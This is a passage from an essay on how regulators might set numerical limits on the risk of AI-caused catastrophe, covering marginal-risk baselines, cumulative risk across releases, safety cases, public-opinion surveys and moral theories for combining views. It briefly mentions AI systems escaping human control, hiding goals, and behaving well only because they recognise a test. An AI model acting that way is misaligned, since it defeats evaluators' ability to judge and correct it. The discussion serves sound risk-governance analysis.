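Many AI companies assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. This is often sensible. If a library already holds the instructions for making a poison, a model that repeats them adds little danger. For risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

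European transport regulators use a similar test, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This works for railways because existing trains have a long record that the public has accepted. An AI company may instead compare its model with human experts, the world before AI, its own last model or a competitor's. The result differs with each baseline, and anyone who uses one assumes that the risk already present is acceptable or unavoidable.

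Suppose each new model is compared with the last and may be up to 10% riskier, and the first carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. After 25 further releases, a model could carry a risk of about 1.1%, nearly eleven times the original, without any release having exceeded the 10% limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the world before advanced AI, would show the whole increase.

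Judging a release by how much risk it adds to competitors' releases can also leave no company responsible for the total risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and releasing either one would create a 1% chance that a terrorist causes a catastrophe. Releasing both would still create a 1% chance, because the terrorist needs only one model. Each company can then correctly argue that its own release adds no risk if the other company releases too, so both pass a marginal test and neither takes responsibility for the 1%. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. A regulator with authority over both companies could compare releasing both models with releasing neither.

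Koessler and colleagues distinguish cyberattacks, which happened before AI, from the risk that an AI system escapes human control, which has no natural baseline. Compared with a world without advanced AI, the marginal risk of losing control is the whole risk. A company that instead measures marginal risk against the previous model treats that model's chance of causing extinction as acceptable.

### Adding up releases and kinds of risk

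The EU's code asks whether the risks from a particular model are acceptable. But even a strict limit on each model can allow a large total, as Häggström feared. If every release carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 35 releases is

1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 51%

Keeping the total risk from all 35 releases at 2% would limit each one to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. A regulator who didn't want to guess the number of releases could cap the whole industry's total risk and stop approving new models once companies had reached the cap.

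The 51% figure holds only if the risks are independent. If the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a common training method produces models with hidden goals, the risks overlap. In the extreme case, either every model is dangerous or none is, and the total stays at 2% however many models companies release. Surviving the early releases would then be good evidence that later ones are safe. The risks probably overlap only in part, because models share methods but each new one may have dangerous abilities that earlier ones lacked.

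The same problem arises within a single model when a company judges each kind of danger separately. American regulators used to set three limits of 30 in a million for rocket launches, one each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. An AI company that accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe from each of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would be accepting about 3% in total. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits for more narrowly defined risks.

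### What a safety case would have to prove

Companies have begun to use safety cases to justify releasing a model, though so far mostly for particular risks. A developer might argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. If it has that ability, the developer can argue that monitoring and other controls would stop it, or that the model is very unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Each argument needs different evidence, and the last is especially hard to support if the model behaves well because it has recognised a test.

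A safety case is supposed to show that a system is safe enough, so the developer has to know what "enough" means. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals under which a safety case would show that the probability of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for a set period of deployment. Without a stated level, a reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion but not whether the conclusion is strong enough. If the level is 8 in a billion, the chance that the argument itself is flawed could far exceed it, which was also the problem in the collider debate.

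In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that safety cases are no substitute for estimating how likely and how severe different disasters are. In one arrangement they describe, developers would build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. They leave the level of those limits to policymakers because they regard it as a question for democratic deliberation.

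### The case for leaving numbers out

The best reason to omit a maximum probability is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell whether it exceeds that maximum. Touzet and colleagues describe AI risk modelling as in its infancy. Most public estimates measure what a model can do, which is only one input to the risk. They often leave out who would misuse the model, what defences those people would face and whether several safeguards might fail together.

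Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and make estimates seem more precise than they are. If experts' estimates of the same model's risk range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, a company could choose the assumptions that bring it under a limit of 1 in 10,000 and present the result as scientific. A rule requiring specific tests, stronger security or a limited release would be easier to enforce than a numerical limit.

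But under rules of that kind, someone still has to decide how much risk to take. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model. They also found that verbal risk limits, such as proceeding only if the risk is "low", appear to be very uncommon in the regulation of other industries. Regulators there often have better data, but they have to defend their figures in public. A company that has never stated a figure can relax its standard without anyone noticing.

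Uncertainty about measurement weakens some limits more than others. A limit of 8 in a billion would in effect be a ban, but a limit of 1% requires much less precision. It would stop a release whose developer estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe, even if the true figure might be several times higher or lower.

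## Setting one threshold when people disagree

A regulator who set a legal limit on AI risk would be choosing for people who disagree about what extinction would destroy. Surveys give some idea of people's views and how firmly they hold them.

### How bad people think extinction would be

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tried a version of Parfit's comparison on the public. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. Those who did then judged which difference was greater, the one between no deaths and 80%, or the one between 80% and 100%. Those who picked the second considered extinction uniquely bad.

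Other groups answered altered versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third reminded people that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and a fourth described that future as better than today in every way. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
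|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Adding a few sentences of text turned a minority view into a majority view. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook what comes later. But the rise from 50% to 77% in the British sample came from stipulating how good the future will be, so some of the apparent moral disagreement is disagreement about what will happen.

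Public opinion also doesn't fully match either of the views behind the running example. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that people thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which conflicts with the strict person-affecting view. They cared about average as well as total welfare, and even preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the greater total. The paper's nine experiments had 5,776 participants. The earlier study had 183, all Americans, whose overall rating of whether an extra happy person makes the world better was 4.45 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

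People may also think a future is worth creating only if it would be very good. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding by Caviola and colleagues that people on average wanted about 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. By that standard, humanity's future would be worth having only if fewer than about 1 in 100 lives were unhappy. But people may apply a lower standard to letting their own world continue than to creating a new one.

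### What risk people say they would accept

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports how likely people thought extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become the very highest priority of governments and society. Among 185 Americans, the median answer was 30%, and the median estimate of the actual likelihood was 5%. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 40% and 15%. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But when a question mentioned no other issue, 63% of the first American group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority.

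American voters show the same pattern with AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

None of these figures is a risk threshold. A person can put hospitals ahead of extinction in a budget and still refuse to let a company take a 1% chance of killing everyone. The percentages are also easy to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked some of them about a threat to a city of a million people. Asking this question first cut the median "required" likelihood of extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how people ranked extinction against other problems. In another experiment, people who took a short course in expected-value reasoning still gave a required likelihood of about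 20%, and they gave lower estimates of the danger.

An Australian poll came closer to asking for a threshold. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Airliners kill about 150 people a year. If AI could cause no more deaths than that on average, the permitted chance of extinction would be about 2 in 100 million a year. But respondents may have been thinking of a medical chatbot or a driverless car, and their answer doesn't show that they would treat one catastrophe like many separate accidents.

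The poll also found that 80% of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simple model, the 20 years alone would justify a risk of up to 33%. Häggström had guessed that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk for the prospect of living to 1,000, and the poll suggests that about half of them would refuse.

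The poll doesn't show why people refused. Some may care about later generations, some may dislike any gamble with their lives, and some may not believe the promise, since Noetel also found that only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Not knowing their reasons is awkward for a regulator, because each reason would lead to a different limit if the benefits changed.

Recent American polls show strong support for AI rules but don't indicate how strict those rules should be. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. According to CBS News' *Will AI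 harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Averaging the two views

If the public can't supply a number, a regulator might try to combine the competing moral views. For the project worth 80 million lives, that would mean combining a limit of 1%, which counts only the living, with a limit of 8 in a billion, which also counts 10^16 future lives.

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for a single person who is unsure which view is right. The simplest method treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. The person gives each view a credence, meaning a probability that it is correct, and then averages. If c is the credence in the view that counts future lives, the average loss from extinction is 8 billion + c × 10^16 lives, and

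p* = 80 million / (80 million + 8 billion + c × 10^16)

At equal credence, the limit is about 1.6 in 100 million, only twice as high as if the person were certain that future lives count. At 1% credence that future lives count, it is about 8 in 10 million. Someone who is 99% sure that only the living matter would have to accept a limit more than 10,000 times stricter than that view implies. Even a one-in-a-million credence that future lives count would more than halve the limit, from 1% to 0.44%.

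Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord proved a general version of this in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). As the number of lives at stake grows, averaging pushes a person towards whatever the total view and its close relatives recommend, even if the person thinks those views are probably wrong. One could take this as a powerful argument for caution about extinction, or as a sign that averaging is flawed. The result resembles Bostrom's mugger, with a small credence in a moral view in place of a small probability.

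Large stakes can also loosen the limit or leave it unchanged. In the earlier example, where successful AI raised humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 92%, counting future lives gave a limit of about 2.2%. Someone who gives that view only 1% credence and otherwise favors a 1% limit would still get about 2.2% by averaging. But if a person gave 1% credence to the view that those 10^16 lives would be good and another 1% to the view that they would be equally bad, the two would cancel and the limit would return to 1%.

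Averaging is harder to defend when the disagreement is between citizens. If 1% of voters count future lives and 99% don't, averaging lets the 1% more or less decide the threshold, because they believe more is at stake. Any group could then gain influence by claiming that even more was at stake.

### Ways to limit the influence of large stakes

The averages above assume that a present life has the same value on both views. This is an extra assumption, like an exchange rate between two currencies, and neither view requires it. It seems natural because both sides agree that 8 billion deaths would be terrible.

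One alternative is to rescale the views so that the difference between the project's best and worst outcomes counts the same on each. The person who cares about 10^16 lives then has no more at stake than the person who cares about 8 billion, and the combined limit is the weighted average of their separate limits. At equal credence it is about 0.5%, 300,000 times looser than before. But replacing 10^16 future lives with 10^20 would hardly change the limit, so a person who believes that future people matter could fairly complain that the method ignores how many there are.

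A second approach is the moral parliament, which Bostrom proposed in 2009 and Toby Ord later developed with Toby Newberry. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the credence assigned to it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. If they voted on the threshold alone, a party with 51% of the delegates could set the limit at 1% whatever the others wanted. To give smaller parties some bargaining power, Bostrom asks the delegates to negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

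Suppose 99 delegates count only the living and one also counts future lives. A project with a 0.9% risk barely passes the majority's test. For people alive now, the expected gain is about 79 million lives and the expected loss is 72 million, a net benefit of 7 million. The lone delegate thinks the project would lose 90 trillion lives on average, and would trade almost anything to stop it, including a vote on hospitals or pensions that the others care about more. At a risk of 0.1%, the net benefit to the living is about 72 million lives, so the majority would want much more in return for stopping the project. The limit would probably end up somewhat below 1%, but how far below depends on what else is on the agenda.

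A negotiator might also take the geometric mean of the two limits, because they differ by a factor of about a million. The table compares the thresholds these methods would give.

| Method | Equal weight on both views | 1% weight on future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a present life worth the same on both | 1.6 in 100 million | 8 in 10 million |
| Average, with equal stakes on both | 0.5% | 0.98% |
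| Vote on the threshold alone | Tie | 1% |
| Split the difference in orders of magnitude | 9 in a million | 0.86% |

These methods replace a disagreement about the value of the future with one about how to combine views. People who know which threshold each method would produce will tend to favour the method that produces the threshold they already support.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

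The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that people need to settle their deepest disagreements before they make law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observes that people often agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. Some people may support a law that protects endangered species because they think species matter in themselves, others because they worry about ecosystems, and others because they hope to find new medicines.

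People can reach similar agreements about AI. In the running example, people who count only the living and people who count 10^16 future lives both reject a 5% chance of extinction. Someone who shares the philosopher Johann Frick's view that humanity has a value of its own, however many people there will be, might reject it too. They could also agree on safeguards such as the off switch that 86% of American voters want, or a ban on designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. Many estimates of the risk from AI are above 1%, so even a shared ceiling of 1% would be a serious constraint.

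The agreement can fail in two ways. A person who counts only the living but expects AI to bring a gain worth 800 million lives has a break-even risk of about 9%, so they would reject the ceiling. Sunstein's approach also becomes less useful as AI gets safer. If developers got the risk down to 1 in 10,000, the agreement would end, because one side would want to go ahead and the other would still see a risk more than 10,000 times too high.

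### Public reason and majority rule

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and the foundations of morality. He concluded that they should decide the most basic questions of justice using what he called public reason, meaning reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept.

A regulator who followed this principle could not justify a limit by asserting that 10^16 possible lives each count as much as an existing one, because many reasonable people reject the total view. The regulator also could not assert that future people count for nothing. Everyone can accept that the state should protect its citizens from being killed. Rawls also thought that each generation owes the next a fair share of resources and working institutions. But that duty, like the radiation limit at Yucca Mountain, assumes that there will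 be a next generation, so it is unclear whether a generation that ended humanity would have violated it.

Public reason therefore restricts which arguments can be used to justify a threshold, but it doesn't determine what the threshold should be. In practice it would probably lead to a threshold based on the deaths of living people, since that is the loss everybody recognises.

Majority rule does produce a threshold. If each voter names the highest risk they would accept, and everyone prefers limits closer to their own, the median answer can beat any other in a vote. For the bargain in the Australian poll, that median is about 1%, since half would refuse a 1% risk. Unlike a calculation, a vote may also produce a result that the losers accept as fair.

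But this majority may be fragile. A short reminder about the future more than doubled the share of British people who found extinction uniquely bad, so whoever drafts the question can strongly influence the result. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and argue for several days, might produce steadier answers, but they might also be different ones. In the experiments, reflection strengthened people's preference for greater total welfare, which suggests that an assembly would want a stricter limit than people answering a quick poll. Shulman and Thornley, who want policies that voters would accept, would have to decide which of these results to count.

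Voters in one country would also set the risk for everyone else. An American majority represents about 4% of the people human extinction would kill, and none of the people it would prevent from being born.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists object to adding up votes or lives. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an action is wrong if every set of principles that allows it could be reasonably rejected by somebody. He tests a principle by comparing the complaints that individuals could make against it, one person at a time, so a million people's mild headaches do not outweigh one person's death.

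When applied to a risk, one version compares each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If the project in the running example spreads its benefits evenly, each of 8 billion people gains the equivalent of 1% of a life, and nobody has a reasonable complaint as long as the risk is below about 1%. If some people would gain only half as much, they could object to any risk above about 0.5%. Someone who would gain nothing could object to any risk at all, unless others had a stronger complaint about being denied the benefit.

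That exception can make contractualism very permissive. Suppose the same total gain consists of a cure for 80 million people who would otherwise die. If the risk of extinction is p, each sick person gains a 1 − p chance of living and each healthy person takes on a p chance of dying. If only the strongest complaint on each side matters, contractualism permits any risk below 50%, even though almost 100 times as many healthy people would bear it. A contractualist can avoid this by holding that it is worse to expose somebody to a new danger than to fail to save somebody from an existing one. The limit would then depend largely on how much worse it is.

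Future people have little influence under this approach. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Emma Curran notes that an effort to prevent catastrophe for the sake of the far future may lower the risk by one in a million, so it improves any particular future person's prospects by at most that much. Longtermists get an enormous benefit by adding up these tiny improvements over a vast number of people. Curran argues that anyone sceptical of adding them up should find each future person's claim extremely weak, whether judged before or after the outcome is known, and that present people with urgent needs will usually have stronger claims.

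Her argument is about whom to help, but a company that creates a new danger may owe people more than a government that fails to remove an old one. Extinction raises a further difficulty, because the people who would have lived never exist, and most contractualists think only actual people can have complaints. Their limit would then protect the living, and future generations would affect it only as far as the living care about them.

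### When nobody can opt out

Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) objects to asking each person for consent, which seems a natural way to justify a risk to them. Giving everyone a veto would stop every large project, and outvoting the people who refuse would give a project majority support but not their consent.

For AI, everyone on Earth would have to consent. If one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Young children and people not yet born can't give informed consent. A regulator could imagine what they would agree to, but that would be the regulator's own judgment about whether the risk is reasonable.

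Requiring unanimous consent also protects whatever would happen without the project. In the last example, a single healthy objector could block the project and condemn 80 million sick people to die of their illness, which they never agreed to. Anyone who treats consent as decisive has to explain why unanimous consent is needed to build AI when no consent is needed to forgo it.

Hansson's own proposal, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), replaces consent with fair exchange. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but each gains from being able to drive. An AI project might meet this condition if its benefits reached everyone, but not if a few thousand shareholders received most of them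 while 8 billion people shared the danger. A regulator could enforce the condition, for example by requiring new medicines to be shared widely. But the condition doesn't determine how large a risk a fair system may include, and people who are never born can't share in the advantages.

### Can a threshold be neutral?

Critics of neutrality can point out that every threshold implies a price. If a regulator allows a risk of up to p for a project with a gain of G, the limit makes sense as a break-even risk only if the loss from extinction is

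L = G × (1 − p)/p

For the project worth 80 million lives, a limit of 1% implies a loss of about 8 billion lives, roughly the present population, so it gives no weight to anyone not yet born. A limit of 1 in 10,000 implies a loss of 800 billion, a hundred times the present population. The limit affects future people in the same way whether or not the regulator thought about them. On this argument, a regulator that leaves future generations out because their value is controversial in effect sides with people who think future generations don't count. Declining to set a limit doesn't avoid the problem, because companies would then choose the risk themselves.

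A defender of neutrality can reply that this confuses the effect of a rule with its justification. A state that enforces no religion isn't declaring all religions false, even though some believers would do better under a different policy. Similarly, a regulator could forbid a 1% chance of killing everyone because the living have a right to protection, and take no position on what else would be lost. It may have chosen the number without weighing gains against losses, so the formula doesn't reveal what it believes. British regulators chose 1 in 10,000 for the public by comparing it with other risks people run, and that number doesn't show what they thought about human extinction.

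This reply is convincing for a ceiling. A rule that forbids risks above 1% doesn't imply that lower risks are acceptable, and people who want a stricter rule can support it as a first step. The reply is much less convincing for a licence. When a developer applies to release a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the regulator must approve or refuse it, and in the running example the right decision depends on whether future lives count. A British-style duty to keep reducing the risk only postpones this choice, because the regulator must eventually decide when the lives that further delay might save no longer justify it, and whether to count future lives among them.

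The comparison with religion also fails here. Under religious freedom, people who disagree can each live by their own beliefs. But everyone shares the same risk of extinction, so one citizen cannot live with a 1% risk while another lives with a risk of 8 in a billion.

A regulator could try to keep the question open by starting with a strict limit and loosening it if the public became convinced that it was too strict. If a limit was too loose and led to extinction, nobody would be left to correct it. This is a good reason to lean towards caution while people are still making up their minds, and it appeals to people on both sides. But the strict limit still isn't neutral, because some people whom an earlier AI would have saved would die during the delay, and their deaths would also be irreversible.
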